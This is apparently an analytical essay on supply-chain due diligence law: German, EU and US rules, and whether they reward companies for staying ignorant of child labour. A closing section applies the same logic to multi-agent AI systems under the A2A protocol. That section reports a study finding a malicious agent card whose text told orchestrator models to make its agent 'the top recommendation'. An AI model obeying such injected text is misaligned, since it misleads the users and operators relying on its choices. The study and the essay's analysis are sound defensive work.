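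The boot manufacturer would probably win for the same reason, since it buys an unknown quantity of the tannery's leather through two other firms. The broad test for knowledge didn't help the miners because they also had to meet a narrow test for involvement.

A closer relationship can lead to a different result. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit allowed a claim against the software company Salesforce to proceed. Salesforce had supplied tailored software and advice to Backpage, a website where a trafficker had advertised a girl who had run away from home at thirteen. The court accepted that Salesforce could have taken part in Backpage's venture and should have known about its illegal business, even if it did not know about this girl. The two rulings give buyers a reason to avoid close involvement with their suppliers. A manufacturer that visits its tannery, trains the managers and signs a long contract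 looks more like a participant than one that buys through dealers and asks no questions. But the more involved manufacturer is also much better placed to help the children.

US export controls address the temptation to stay ignorant more directly. They restrict sales of sensitive goods to certain countries, users and purposes, such as foreign weapons programmes. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, which the authorities can infer when somebody consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning facts. This definition is close to willful blindness. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, adds practical instructions in its "Know Your Customer" guidance.

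An exporter has to watch for "red flags" in the information it receives. One of the agency's examples is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. The exporter must inquire about any red flag before it ships the goods, but if there is none, it generally has no duty to check what the customer tells it.

The guidance then tells exporters "Do not self-blind". They must not cut off information that would reach them in the normal course of business, for example by telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing how they will use the product. A policy of avoiding bad news doesn't protect the exporter and will usually count against it when the agency sets a penalty. The agency may also treat the lack of a procedure for passing employees' suspicions to senior managers as self-blinding.

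This approach suits cases in which a company deliberately shuts out information. If similar guidance applied to supply chains, the boot manufacturer could not tell the Portuguese factory to leave the tanneries' names off its invoices, or have a lawyer intercept audit reports so that buyers never saw them. The authority wouldn't have to identify one person who both believed that children worked at the tannery and acted to avoid confirming it, because the policy would be the evidence. But the guidance covers only information that would otherwise reach the company in the normal course of business. A manufacturer that receives no news about its tanneries that way, and never asks for any, would not be self-blinding.

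### Trusting a supplier's own declaration

Omnibus I contains a much weaker standard in its rules on sustainability reporting, which now apply to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. To spare smaller firms long questionnaires, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) lets suppliers with no more than 1,000 employees refuse requests for information beyond a set of voluntary standards. The reporting company may rely on a supplier's declaration of its own size without verifying it, unless the company knows, or "can reasonably be expected to know", that the declaration is manifestly incorrect.

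Suppose the Portuguese factory declares 900 employees, but an audit report in the manufacturer's files gives 1,600. The manufacturer should know that the declaration is wrong. If the true figure is 1,050 and appears only in a Portuguese register, the manufacturer can probably rely on the declaration. The rule covers information the company already holds, and perhaps a few facts it could hardly miss, such as a number on the factory's home page. The error must also be manifest, so a company can have doubts and do nothing about them.

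The factory and the manufacturer might both like a declaration that slightly understates the factory's headcount, because the factory gets fewer questions and the manufacturer has less information to collect. The damage is limited because the declaration concerns only the supplier's size, and the cap on questions applies only to sustainability reporting. Separate rules in the directive limit what a company may ask its business partners for due diligence. A supplier also knows its exact headcount and has little reason to be ashamed of it.

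None of this is true of child labour, and German guidance treats declarations about working conditions very differently. According to the FAQ, a supplier's signed statement does not by itself fulfil the company's duties towards that supplier, and companies that replace their own risk analysis with such statements must expect BAFA to investigate. This distinction is right, because if a manufacturer could rely on a tannery's declaration that it employs no children, as long as the declaration was not manifestly false, the cheapest way to comply would be to collect signatures and avoid anything that might contradict them.

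The three messages about the tannery make the rules easier to compare, assuming each message concerns the fact that matters under the rule being applied.

| Rule | Unread email to the company | Report known across the industry | Obscure local article |
|---|---|---|---|
| German act, as the FAQ reads it | Counts if it contains verifiable facts | Counts if the company can reasonably trace the risk to its own supply chain | Doesn't count unless someone passes it on |
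| US trafficking statute | Probably counts, but only against a participant in the venture | May count, but only against a participant in the venture | Probably doesn't count |
| US export controls | Counts if it raises a red flag | Counts if it reaches the company and raises a red flag | Doesn't count |
| EU self-declaration rule | Counts if it makes the error manifest | May count if it makes the error manifest | Doesn't count |

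None of the four rules would require the manufacturer to find the article about the injured boy, and they work better when someone else has already investigated.

### Hindsight and vague standards

Warning signs look obvious after a scandal. A manufacturer may have received 300 reports about its suppliers in a year, only one of them about the tannery, but an official who knows what happened there will find it hard to see that report as one among 300. The government has tried to address this problem by requiring BAFA to judge a company's decisions by what was appropriate at the time. A company that plausibly weighed the relevant criteria has done its duty even if a violation later comes to light.

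Telling people to ignore hindsight may not be enough. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers to judge whether a city should take a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who didn't know the outcome thought the precaution worthwhile. More than half of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking it. An instruction meant to counteract hindsight made no significant difference. BAFA's staff have more training than these volunteers, but they open many of their cases because something has already gone wrong.

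Hindsight matters less for section 9(3) than for a claim for damages, because the first consequence of substantiated knowledge is only that the company must analyse the risk. If an official wrongly thinks that a report should have prompted an inquiry, the company is blamed for saving perhaps €50,000 by not inquiring, rather than for the injury to a child. The company can also protect itself by recording at the time why it set a report aside. Staff may spend their days writing these justifications, but they must at least read the reports to do so.

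Vagueness is a more serious objection. "Average experience", "reasonable efforts" and "known industry-wide" are little help to a company deciding whether to subscribe to a news service or how many NGO reports to read. Legal certainty was one of the best reasons for a knowledge trigger, and a broad reading of knowledge loses much of that certainty. The vagueness may lead a cautious company to think the standard requires more than it does, and a careless one to assume it is too loose to be enforced.

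The industry's usual practice is a clearer standard but a dangerous one. If every shoe company ignored reports about tanneries, the reports might never become common knowledge in the trade, and a competent employee would not normally know about them. An American court faced a similar problem in 1932 in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. They had no working radios, so they missed the weather forecast that would have kept them in port, but few other tug owners supplied radios either. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The FAQ partly follows this logic, since it judges the imaginary employee's company by the legal requirements for risk management rather than by what competitors do. But it still uses the industry to decide which reports count and which tracing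 methods a company must try.

BAFA could make the standard more precise by naming the sources that companies should check. It already publishes a list of the indices and other sources behind its internal database of risks by country, sector and raw material. If it announced that a properly organised company checks these sources once a year, companies would know roughly what to read. A warning about tanneries would reach even more companies if it appeared in BAFA's official guidance, which every human rights officer has to take note of. However, BAFA has stopped developing the database, and its guidance on remedial measures, due in December 2025, still had no publication date in July 2026.

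### Who checks what companies should have known

A should-have-known standard changes a company's calculation only if it has a real chance of being enforced. In September 2025 the economics ministry, with the labour ministry's agreement, told BAFA to impose fines only in serious cases and to stop reviewing company reports. heise online's *Ministry of Economic Affairs effectively abolishes supply chain law* quotes the instruction as asking for a "cautious and company-friendly" approach. The government's bill would also remove nine of the act's thirteen administrative offences, according to *Sustainability*, a notice from the German chamber of auditors (WPK).

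In August 2026, after months of research, ZDFheute's *Reiche und die Lieferketten* (2026) concluded that the ministry, under Katherina Reiche, was apparently undermining the act through staffing decisions and interference in BAFA's work. Besides the shortage of inspectors, it found that two people were running all eight units of the supply chain division. BAFA's vice-president had been acting head of the division for more than two years. In an internal letter, the ministry welcomed BAFA's use of available supply chain staff in other areas. The next day, van Rinsum (2026), in *Pflichten für Unternehmen*, also described staff shortages and instructions from above.

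According to FEMNET's *Investigative research reveals*, a press release from the alliance that campaigned for the act, insiders also spoke of pressure to close cases quickly, leave violations unpunished and not take up new complaints. A lawyer quoted in it said that the head of unit responsible for one complaint had changed four times in three years. In another case, BAFA had not decided after a year and a half whether the complaint was admissible. The alliance wants stricter enforcement and picks its examples accordingly, but BAFA could easily refute these details if they were wrong.

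The ministry confirmed the staffing figures to ZDF. It had already rejected the broader criticism in July, when it answered questions from the Greens in a document published as the Bundestag's *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026). In the government's view, BAFA fully meets its legal duties. The ministry said BAFA had reassigned 43 people on its own responsibility, 19 of them to a subsidy scheme for electric cars, and had merely informed the ministry. It also said the September instruction was the only one it had given on checks, guidance or staff in the division since January 2025.

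The letter ZDF obtained doesn't contradict this, because welcoming a transfer is different from ordering it. The difference hardly matters to a company deciding whether to read its mail. ZDF also quotes Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law at the University of Trier, who sees a problem for the rule of law when the state can no longer ensure enforcement because it lacks staff. In its bill, the government assumes that the office's staffing needs will stay the same.

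The figures in the ministry's answer don't fully support either side. BAFA completed 386 checks in the first nine months of 2025 and 331 in the following eight, so its monthly output hardly changed. It also began 85 checks in response to the 137 applications it received between January and late June 2026, which suggests that it was not generally refusing to take up complaints. But it finished only three application cases in that time. Completed fine proceedings fell from 11 to three between the same two periods of 2025 and 2026.

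BAFA had estimated that it could carry out about 1,100 risk-based checks without a specific cause in 2025, but it opened 308. In 2026 it gave such checks low priority because the ministry had not finished preparing the year's inspection plan. From January to May 2026, BAFA began only 13 checks on its own initiative, all of them after tip-offs. These checks covered indirect suppliers, among other subjects, so BAFA had not abandoned section 9(3).

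In the earlier example, looking cost the manufacturer €210,000 more than not looking. A fine for ignoring substantiated knowledge therefore has to exceed €210,000 divided by the chance of paying it. In 2024 BAFA carried out 851 checks on its own initiative, enough to cover about 17% of the roughly 5,000 companies under the act if it checked none twice. If every check had uncovered the failure and led to a fine, a fine of about €1.2 million would have been enough. At the pace of early 2026, all new checks, including those based on applications, would reach about 4% of companies in a year, and on the same assumption the fine would have to exceed €5 million. Since most checks don't end in a fine, the real figures would be much higher.

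Even this calculation overstates how well the system works, because the remaining checks go to companies that someone has complained about. Checks without a specific cause were BAFA's main way of finding a neglected inbox, or a famous report that nobody at the company had read, before an outsider linked the company to an abuse. The tannery's workers don't know who buys their leather, so they are unlikely to file an application against the manufacturer. The manufacturer may well have substantiated knowledge in the government's sense, but in 2026 it has little reason to expect a check from BAFA.

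## Duties to look before anything is known

A duty to look would require the boot manufacturer to check its tanneries for problems before anyone had complained or published anything. The German act, even on the government's broad reading, doesn't require it to search for news about them. The EU adopted a duty to look in 2024, nearly replaced it with a knowledge trigger in 2025, and kept it in a lighter form in 2026. Companies don't have to comply until July 2029, so for now the duty can be judged only by its wording and the incentives it creates.

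### Risk instead of distance

The idea of looking for harm before any is known comes from the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these non-binding principles, a company should look for harm linked to its products through any business relationship, with or without a contract. Under the official commentary, a company with too many suppliers to examine them all should identify the general areas where the risk to people is greatest and start there.

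The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that issues standards for multinational companies, turned the duty to look into a procedure in its 2018 guidance. A company first surveys its risks broadly, using what it can learn about its industries, countries, products and business partners, and then examines the riskiest parts closely. Separate OECD guidance for the clothing and footwear industry treats child labour as one of the industry's main risks. A boot manufacturer that followed it would check for child labour in its leather supply without waiting for a tip-off.

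Under both standards, a company's leverage affects how it should respond to a problem but not where it should look for one. The boot manufacturer would start with the tanneries, even though it has no contract with them.

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring either standard. The CSDDD was supposed to make the UN approach binding throughout the EU, as the legal scholar Brunk (2026) explains in *Civil Law Issues Regarding the Implementation of the EU Supply Chain Directive*, an opinion for Oxfam.

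### The dispute over "plausible information"

Article 8 of the CSDDD governs how companies must find harm. In the original version, republished in consolidated form by the European Union (2025), a company first had to map its own operations, its subsidiaries and its business partners, including indirect ones, to identify general areas where harm was most likely and most severe. It then had to assess those areas in depth. If firms at several levels of the chain could provide the necessary information, the company had to turn first, where reasonable, to those where harm was most likely.

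The European Commission's proposal of February 2025 kept the mapping but limited the in-depth assessment to direct business partners. A company would have had to look further only if it had "plausible information" suggesting harm at an indirect partner. The Commission meant objective information that was reasonably likely to be true, such as a complaint or a credible report by journalists or an NGO. According to Brunk, the Commission adopted this test from the German concept of substantiated knowledge.

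The UN human rights office warned that the proposal would shift responsibility away from companies and limit due diligence in the value chain, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. For the boot manufacturer, the first evidence about the tannery would usually have had to come from a worker, a union or a reporter. These sources have far less money than the manufacturer, and some take risks by speaking.

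The Commission's plan had more advantages than a bare knowledge trigger would have had. It would have spared many small firms a questionnaire and made it fairly clear when companies had to look beyond their contractual partners. It also covered companies that had artificially turned a direct supplier into an indirect one. Because companies still had to map the whole chain, they could not have remained entirely unaware of where their risks lay.

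But that last feature would have had an odd result, because the manufacturer could probably have ignored a danger it had already identified. Suppose its mapping showed that tanning in South Asia often involves child labour. This finding is about an industry and a region, whereas plausible information had to suggest harm at an indirect business partner. The manufacturer could probably have set the finding aside and assessed the Portuguese factory instead, with no duty to examine the tanneries until somebody else supplied details about a specific partner.

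In June 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, also chose to focus on direct partners. It wanted companies to look beyond them only if they had objective and verifiable information about harm. It replaced the mapping with a lighter scoping exercise.

Parliament disagreed about direct partners, voting 382 to 249 on 13 November 2025 for a position that restored the risk-based approach across the whole chain. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls this the one remaining positive aspect of a vote in which the centre-right joined the far right to weaken much of the directive. Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December, and the final text combines a scoping exercise with a duty that extends to indirect suppliers.

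### What the final text requires

Suppose the boot manufacturer is large enough to fall under the European Union's directive. Under the final text of February 2026, it begins with a scoping exercise "based solely on reasonably available information". It has to identify general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, but not harm at individual suppliers. It generally may not ask its business partners for information at this stage. It could use its own purchasing records, trade statistics and published reports on child labour, and would presumably conclude that tanning in parts of South Asia is one of its worst risks.

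The manufacturer must then carry out an in-depth assessment of the areas it has picked, to get accurate and reliable information about the harm and its causes. At this stage it may question business partners, but only if it needs the answers. If a partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the manufacturer may ask only for information it cannot reasonably get by other means.

Almost every firm in the boot's supply chain is below that size. The limit would stop the manufacturer from asking a tannery for its country's minimum working age, which anyone can look up. It shouldn't prevent questions about the ages of the tannery's workers, because that information is unlikely to be public. The dealer may still refuse to name its tanneries. However, the directive's protection for trade secrets doesn't cover suppliers' identities when the company needs them and can justify the request. That weakens the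 excuse of a dealer inside the EU, though it may not persuade one outside.

Article 8(2a)(c) also lets a company first assess areas that involve direct business partners when harm is "equally likely to occur or equally severe" in several areas. Suppose the manufacturer thinks that unpaid overtime at the Portuguese factory and child labour at the tanneries are equally likely. Read literally, the "or" allows it to examine the factory first, although child labour is more serious.

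Germany objected to this reading in a statement for the minutes, printed in the Council of the EU's *Draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). In its view, a company may favour direct partners only if the harms are both equally likely and equally severe. It pointed out that the rest of the directive always joins likelihood and severity with "and", as do the UN and OECD standards. It added that the other reading could burden direct suppliers with questions about likely but fairly harmless problems. The Netherlands supported the statement.

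Germany's reading fits the directive's purpose much better, but the wording is against it, and the relevant recital also uses "or". A statement in the minutes carries little legal weight. In *Antonissen* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice refused to interpret a law using a declaration that was not reflected in the law's text. Germany therefore asked the Commission to settle the question in its guidance for companies. The general guidelines are due by 26 July 2027. France also wants them to be clearer about how far companies must go in identifying risks beyond their direct partners.

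Companies must review all this at least every five years. Grabosch (2026) notes in *Implementation of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* that the original directive required a review every twelve months. The German act still does. If a tannery starts employing children at a random point in the five-year cycle, the next regular review is on average two and a half years away, compared with six months under a yearly cycle.

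The directive requires an earlier review after a significant change, or whenever there are reasonable grounds to believe that new risks may have arisen. Between regular reviews, it therefore relies on something close to a knowledge trigger. Its wording is better than the German wording in one respect, because the duty depends on whether reasonable grounds exist, not on whether the company has them. A well-known report about the tanneries might therefore be enough to require a review even if nobody at the manufacturer had received it.

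### Can a company keep information unavailable?

If a company has to consider only information that is reasonably available, it might try to limit what is available. Whether this works depends on what "available" means. Grabosch writes that the scoping exercise has to consider only "existing information". That could mean information already in the company's files, or information that exists anywhere and is easy to find.

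The second meaning is more plausible. If only the company's own files counted, lawmakers would not have needed to explain that scoping generally excludes requests to business partners. The directive also lists independent reports, digital tools and industry initiatives among the resources companies may use to identify harm. But one recital gives companies "flexibility in judging what information is reasonably available to them", and a company that prefers not to know will use that flexibility.

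Much of the information the manufacturer needs for scoping is outside its control. Country reports on child labour exist whether or not it reads them, and it can recognise tanning as a risky trade without knowing the name of a single tannery. This is the main advantage of scoping over the German trigger, which depends on information about a possible violation that somebody can connect to the company.

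The manufacturer can, however, control whether it knows where its leather comes from. Suppose 10% of tanneries in South Asia employ children, compared with 0.5% elsewhere, and a third of the leather on the market comes from South Asia. If the manufacturer knows that its leather is South Asian, it will estimate a 10% chance of child labour at each tannery. If it doesn't know the origin and uses the market average, it will estimate about 3.7%. Now suppose that the rubber for its soles carries a 5% chance of equally serious abuse. The manufacturer will examine leather first if it knows the leather's origin, and rubber first if it doesn't.

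A company could exploit this by keeping the origin of its materials off its invoices, then saying that the information wasn't available and that the directive discouraged it from asking. The incentive to stay ignorant would return, though it would be weaker than under the German trigger because the company would still have to examine something. The problem would be worse for minor ingredients, such as the glue and dye in a boot, because a manufacturer may not know what they contain.

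The Commission could close most of this gap in its guidelines by telling companies to treat an unknown origin as the riskiest plausible one. The manufacturer would gain nothing from invoices that leave the origin blank, and could lower its apparent risk only by finding out more. The directive gives this approach some support, because it requires companies to consider whether a business partner is itself subject to a due diligence law and how well the authorities enforce the law where the partner operates. A manufacturer that does not know the country cannot claim that either factor is reassuring.

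Article 10 offers further protection by requiring companies to act on potential harm that they have identified or "should have" identified, and Article 11 imposes a parallel duty for actual harm. A manufacturer that deliberately scoped its supply chain badly would therefore remain responsible for what a proper search would have found. If it searched properly and still missed the children, it would not face a penalty. However, an authority has to distinguish a bad search from a proper one that missed something, and a company has an incentive to conduct a search that looks respectable and finds little.

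The penalties could be large enough to give companies a reason to search. The directive sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover, which is at least €45 million for a company above the turnover threshold. The manufacturer in the earlier example saved €210,000 by not looking. A chance of about one in 200 of receiving the maximum fine for failing to search would outweigh that saving. With a more realistic fine of €1 million, the chance would have to exceed 21%. Companies must keep records of their due diligence for at least five years, so the authority would at least have something to inspect.

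### Lowering the price of bad news

The final text also reduces the legal risk of finding a problem. Suppose the manufacturer's search turns up 30 problems and it can deal with only five this year. It now has a written list of 25 unaddressed problems, which would be awkward evidence if the authority opened a case. Under Article 9(4), the manufacturer cannot be penalized merely for not addressing a less significant harm, provided that it set its priorities properly by severity and likelihood. It must still address the remaining problems later.

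Article 10(6) covers problems the company cannot solve by ordinary means. The original directive could ultimately require the company to end the business relationship, but according to Brunk, the amendments removed this obligation. As a last resort, the company must stop making new deals with the partner, suspend the relationship if the contract allows, and adopt a stricter action plan if it has a reasonable chance of working. While that chance exists, staying with the partner cannot by itself lead to a penalty or liability under the directive. The company also doesn't have to suspend the relationship if doing so would probably cause manifestly worse harm. Article 11(7) contains the same rules for harm that has already occurred, such as when children are working in the tannery.

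Together these provisions might let the manufacturer spread its spending over several years, share it with other buyers, and keep its supplier in the meantime. Suppose this cuts the cost of acting in the earlier example from €2 million to €800,000 and the other figures stay the same.

| | Acting costs €2 million | Acting costs €800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of looking | €250,000 | €130,000 |
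| Expected cost of not looking, no penalty | €40,000 | €16,000 |
| Expected cost of not looking, 20% chance of a €10 million penalty for a missed violation | €200,000 | €176,000 |

Without a penalty, the manufacturer still saves money by not looking, but the saving falls from €210,000 to €114,000. With the penalty, the lower cost of acting makes looking €46,000 cheaper than not looking, when before it was €50,000 more expensive. A legislator can therefore get companies to search either by raising the penalty for not looking or by requiring a little less of them at first when they find something.

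The second method does little for the children if it makes acting on knowledge easy by requiring almost nothing of the company. Much depends on how strictly the authority judges whether a plan has a reasonable expectation of success. A manufacturer could keep a hopeless plan going for years and describe it as continued engagement.

Other parts of the directive make discovering a problem more burdensome. Companies must help small and medium-sized business partners where necessary, sometimes with money, and pay for independent checks on them. A company that caused or contributed to the harm must also remedy it, which the German act doesn't require. The boot manufacturer would probably not have to provide a remedy if it is linked to the tannery only through others, but it might if its own demands for cheap leather had helped to cause the problem.

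### Two stricter designs

The United States and the EU have both written rules that may prevent a company from selling goods whose origin it doesn't know. The American rule concerns Xinjiang, the region in western China where the authorities have put Uyghurs and other minorities into state labour programmes. Since June 2022, US customs has presumed that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by firms on a government list, involve forced labour, which bars them from entering the country.

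Suppose customs officers stop a shipment of boots because they suspect that the cotton lining comes from Xinjiang. The importer can show that the cotton came from somewhere else, with records for each stage from the field to the boot. Or it can accept the link to Xinjiang and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody was forced to work, which is close to impossible in a region where independent auditors cannot operate freely.

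Nobody has to show what the importer knew or should have known. An importer that cannot trace its cotton loses the shipment, whether it was careless or unlucky in its suppliers. If the shipment is worth €2 million and tracing costs €50,000, tracing pays when the importer would otherwise have more than a 2.5% chance of being stopped and losing the shipment. The weak point is that the presumption has no effect on shipments that customs never questions. Suppliers can also send their traceable goods to America and the rest to other markets.

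A presumption works best where abuse is common and the state is responsible for it. It would be crude if applied to the tanneries. If one in ten employs children, a presumption against the whole region would shut out nine innocent tanneries for every guilty one, unless the innocent ones could prove their case, and many small tanneries could not afford to.

The EU's deforestation regulation, adopted in 2023, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, as well as many products made from them. Anyone who first puts these goods on the EU market must show that the goods don't come from land deforested after 2020 and must submit the coordinates of the land where the commodity was produced. For cattle products, this means the coordinates of every establishment that kept the animals. A company that cannot get the coordinates may not sell the goods, so it gains nothing by not asking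 for them.

As adopted, the regulation covers leather but not finished shoes. Whoever imported the South Asian leather into Portugal would need the coordinates of the farms but not of the tannery. An inspector can compare farm coordinates with satellite images taken years apart to see whether a forest has disappeared. Because satellite images can't show whether a thirteen-year-old is working indoors, an address would be far from proof about labour abuses, though it would tell the manufacturer where to send someone.

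The EU has repeatedly postponed the regulation. A December 2025 amendment moved the start to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and to 30 June 2027 for most smaller ones. According to *Neuregelung des Rechts über entwaldungsfreie Produkte geplant* (Hausding, 2026), the German Bundestag scheduled a vote on the accompanying national law for 12 November 2026.

| Rule | What a company must do if it doesn't know the origin of a material | What it risks by staying ignorant |
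|---|---|---|
| German act | Usually nothing until it has actual indications of a violation | Usually nothing |
| Commission's 2025 proposal | Map general risks, and look closer at indirect partners only with plausible information | Little, if it has done the mapping |
| CSDDD as amended in 2026 | Scope general risks and investigate the worst areas | A fine, if the authority finds the search inadequate |
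| US presumption on Xinjiang | Trace the goods if customs suspects a link | Loss of the shipment |
| EU deforestation regulation | Obtain coordinates before the first sale in the EU | Exclusion from the EU market |

### Cost, small suppliers and withdrawal

The stricter rules are the most effective at removing the reward for ignorance, but they also require the most paperwork. Each rule covers one kind of harm, so importers at least know what they have to prove. The CSDDD covers dozens of rights and environmental standards, and requiring proof of origin and good conduct for each would bring back the problem that scoping avoids, which is having to check a million suppliers.

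Small suppliers are better off under the final text than under a duty to question everyone. A company may not request anything from business partners in areas where it has found no likely and severe risks. In risky areas, it should first get what it can from public sources and industry initiatives, so a tannery with six European customers might answer one joint set of questions instead of six. The large company must also pay for independent checks on small partners, which keeps it from passing the cost of its duty down the chain. But these protections make a search more expensive for the company doing it.

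Withdrawal from developing countries is a harder problem. *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*, an iwd article from the employer-funded German Economic Institute, warns that even the slimmed-down directive could lead European companies to buy less from developing countries with opaque production. It notes that German goods imports from developing countries fell by 22% in 2023, the year the German act took effect.

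That figure is weak evidence of the act's effect. Germany's total goods imports also fell by about a tenth that year, partly because energy and raw materials had been exceptionally expensive in 2022. Comparing two years cannot separate the effect of the law from the effects of prices and weak demand. The worry is still reasonable, since the study of German firms that expected to fall under the act found that some stopped importing products from risky countries.

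The CSDDD's safeguards against hasty exits apply only after a company has found a problem. A manufacturer that suspends a partner over child labour has to consider the harm this may do, give reasonable notice and try to limit the damage. But a manufacturer that stops buying South Asian leather right after the scoping exercise, before examining any tannery, can treat this as an ordinary purchasing decision and save the cost of the in-depth assessment.

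Lowering the cost of acting helps here too. In the earlier example, switching to low-risk leather for an extra €150,000 was cheaper than staying and looking. Staying and looking now costs only €130,000, so even a company that thinks only about money is better off staying. The provisions that critics might see as lenient could therefore keep some buyers where they can do some good.

### Germany's plan and the dispute over lowering protection

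The governing coalition's plan of July 2026 would narrow the German act to companies that meet the EU thresholds and replace the knowledge trigger with a risk-based duty for those companies. Germany has little choice about the risk-based duty because, as Brunk explains, member states may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive on identifying harm. They can still add rules for specific products or situations, so Germany might lawfully require companies to trace leather, but it could not impose a general duty to trace everything.

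The coalition's wording could still fall short of the directive. The German government wants to tie checks, especially on smaller and indirect suppliers, to information available with reasonable effort. In the directive, "reasonably available information" limits only the scoping exercise. The later in-depth assessment must produce accurate and reliable information, if necessary by asking the supplier. If the German law applied the limit to both steps, a manufacturer could identify tanning as a high risk, find nothing online about its own tanneries, and stop there. That would bring back much of the incentive to stay ignorant that scoping was supposed to remove.

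The roughly 95% of companies that would leave the act would have no duty under it whether they looked or not, so the question of incentives largely disappears for them. Lawyers disagree about whether Germany may release them. As adopted in 2024, the CSDDD could not be used as grounds for reducing the protection that national law already offered. Some scholars read this as a ban on weakening the German act, while others thought it only stopped governments from blaming the EU for their own political choices.

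Omnibus I added a sentence that expressly allows member states to align existing due diligence laws with the directive, "in particular their scope". Grabosch, who opposes cutting the number of companies covered, accepts that this clause of the directive no longer prevents it. He relies instead on higher-ranking law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires restrictions on protected rights to be necessary and proportionate. In the *Repubblika* case of 2021, the Court of Justice also held that a member state may not reduce its protection of the rule of law. Grabosch thinks this principle could extend to the EU's other founding values, but the case concerned the appointment of judges in Malta, a subject far removed from how many companies a supply chain act covers.

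His argument from the UN Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is more direct. A state that deliberately lowers its protection of these rights must justify this with great care, and Grabosch finds no such justification. The EU never carried out a proper impact assessment for Omnibus I, and the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for this in November 2025. Brunk also doubts that the new sentence in the directive will end the discussion, because it cannot change what the covenant requires.

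The coalition's answer is a new "ambitious" but business-friendly national action plan on business and human rights for 2026 to 2031, which is supposed to safeguard the level of protection. This is not very convincing. Germany passed the act because too few companies had met the voluntary expectations in its previous action plan.

Even so, a German court may well let the cut stand. The covenant ranks as an ordinary federal statute in Germany, and in 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament may depart from a treaty in a later law. People who think Germany has violated their rights can complain to the UN committee that oversees the covenant, but normally only after exhausting the German courts. The committee's views are not binding.

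Koch (2026) reports in *Lieferkettengesetz* that the government was still working on the weaker law in December 2026. Germanwatch, Misereor and Oxfam were asking it to add a right for foreign workers to claim damages in Germany. Omnibus I deleted the EU-wide rule on civil liability but left member states free to create their own. Such a right would make it more expensive for the few companies still covered not to look for harm, at least where victims could trace the harm back to the buyer.

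## What an orchestrator and its operator know about sub-agents

An online travel agency runs an orchestrator that books trips. A customer asks for a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel. The orchestrator finds both, then delegates the payment to a payment company's agent. Before charging the customer's card, the payment agent delegates an identity check to a third agent, which belongs to a company the travel agency has never heard of. The customer uploads a photo of a passport, the check succeeds, and the booking goes through.

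Suppose the identity-checking company keeps the passport photos and sells them. The payment company resembles a direct supplier, since the agency presumably has a contract with it, and the identity-checking company resembles an indirect one. The agency is in much the same position as the boot manufacturer, except that each booking takes seconds and involves no one at the agency.

### What the protocol shows

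Agents from different companies can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google released in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer guide from the foundation that now hosts the protocol, dates version 1.0 to March 2026 and reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

The orchestrator first reads the payment agent's card, a file that describes the agent's skills, address and login method. It then sends a task and can follow the task's status, which might be "working", "completed", "failed" or "input required". At the end it receives the results, in this case a payment confirmation.

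The orchestrator doesn't see how the payment agent did the work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, which means agents can cooperate without sharing their plans, memory or tools. None of the 14 standard fields in an agent card is for listing the other agents that the agent relies on. The payment task can therefore go from "working" to "completed" in the same way whether the payment company checked the passport itself or sent it to a stranger.

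Opacity lets the payment company keep its fraud checks secret and switch to another identity checker without asking its customers to change their software. But *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) notes that opacity also makes it harder to verify work and assign liability, and predicts that companies will need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

An orchestrator sometimes sees signs that a sub-agent has delegated work further. If the identity checker needs an approval, the payment agent can pause its own task and pass the request up to the orchestrator, as Ghumare explains in the second part of the guide. The request doesn't have to name the company that wants the approval, but the orchestrator could at least tell that the payment agent was waiting for something.

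A sub-agent can also attach warnings to its status updates, but under the specification, developers must not rely on these messages to deliver critical information. An orchestrator that loses its connection may miss some of them, and the sub-agent decides which ones to keep in the task's history. The travel agency could therefore fail to receive a warning without doing anything wrong.

An orchestrator can also avoid receiving a task's history by setting the number of messages to zero in its request. This saves money, because the model has less text to process. But if the agency's managers already believed that the identity checker was misusing passports, and chose this setting to avoid confirming it, they would be acting like the purchasing manager who told the leather dealer not to send the inspection report.

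### A card is a supplier's word about itself

The specification calls the agent card a "self-describing manifest". It has the same weakness as the declarations that suppliers sign about themselves, because the company that benefits from the description also writes it.

Some of the information in an agent card can safely be taken on trust, like a supplier's declaration of its own size. If the payment agent's address is wrong, for example, the orchestrator will find out when it tries to connect. But connecting won't show whether the agent handles passports as carefully as its card says, so that claim is more like a tannery's assurance that it employs no children.

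A card's digital signature is optional. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the contents are true (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, *We Have All the Cards*, 2026). The paper also notes that the specification gives no guidance on judging whether a card is trustworthy, beyond checking its format.

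An agent card can mislead an orchestrator, as a tannery's false declaration can mislead a buyer. It also carries a further risk, because its text goes straight into the orchestrator's model, where it can act as an instruction. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid public cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of these harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency analysis service, stated that its agent "should be the top recommendation". There are surely more agents than this, since companies can also share cards privately or through catalogues. The reviewers assessed only the text of the cards, so a card they judged harmless could still belong to an agent that sells passport photos.

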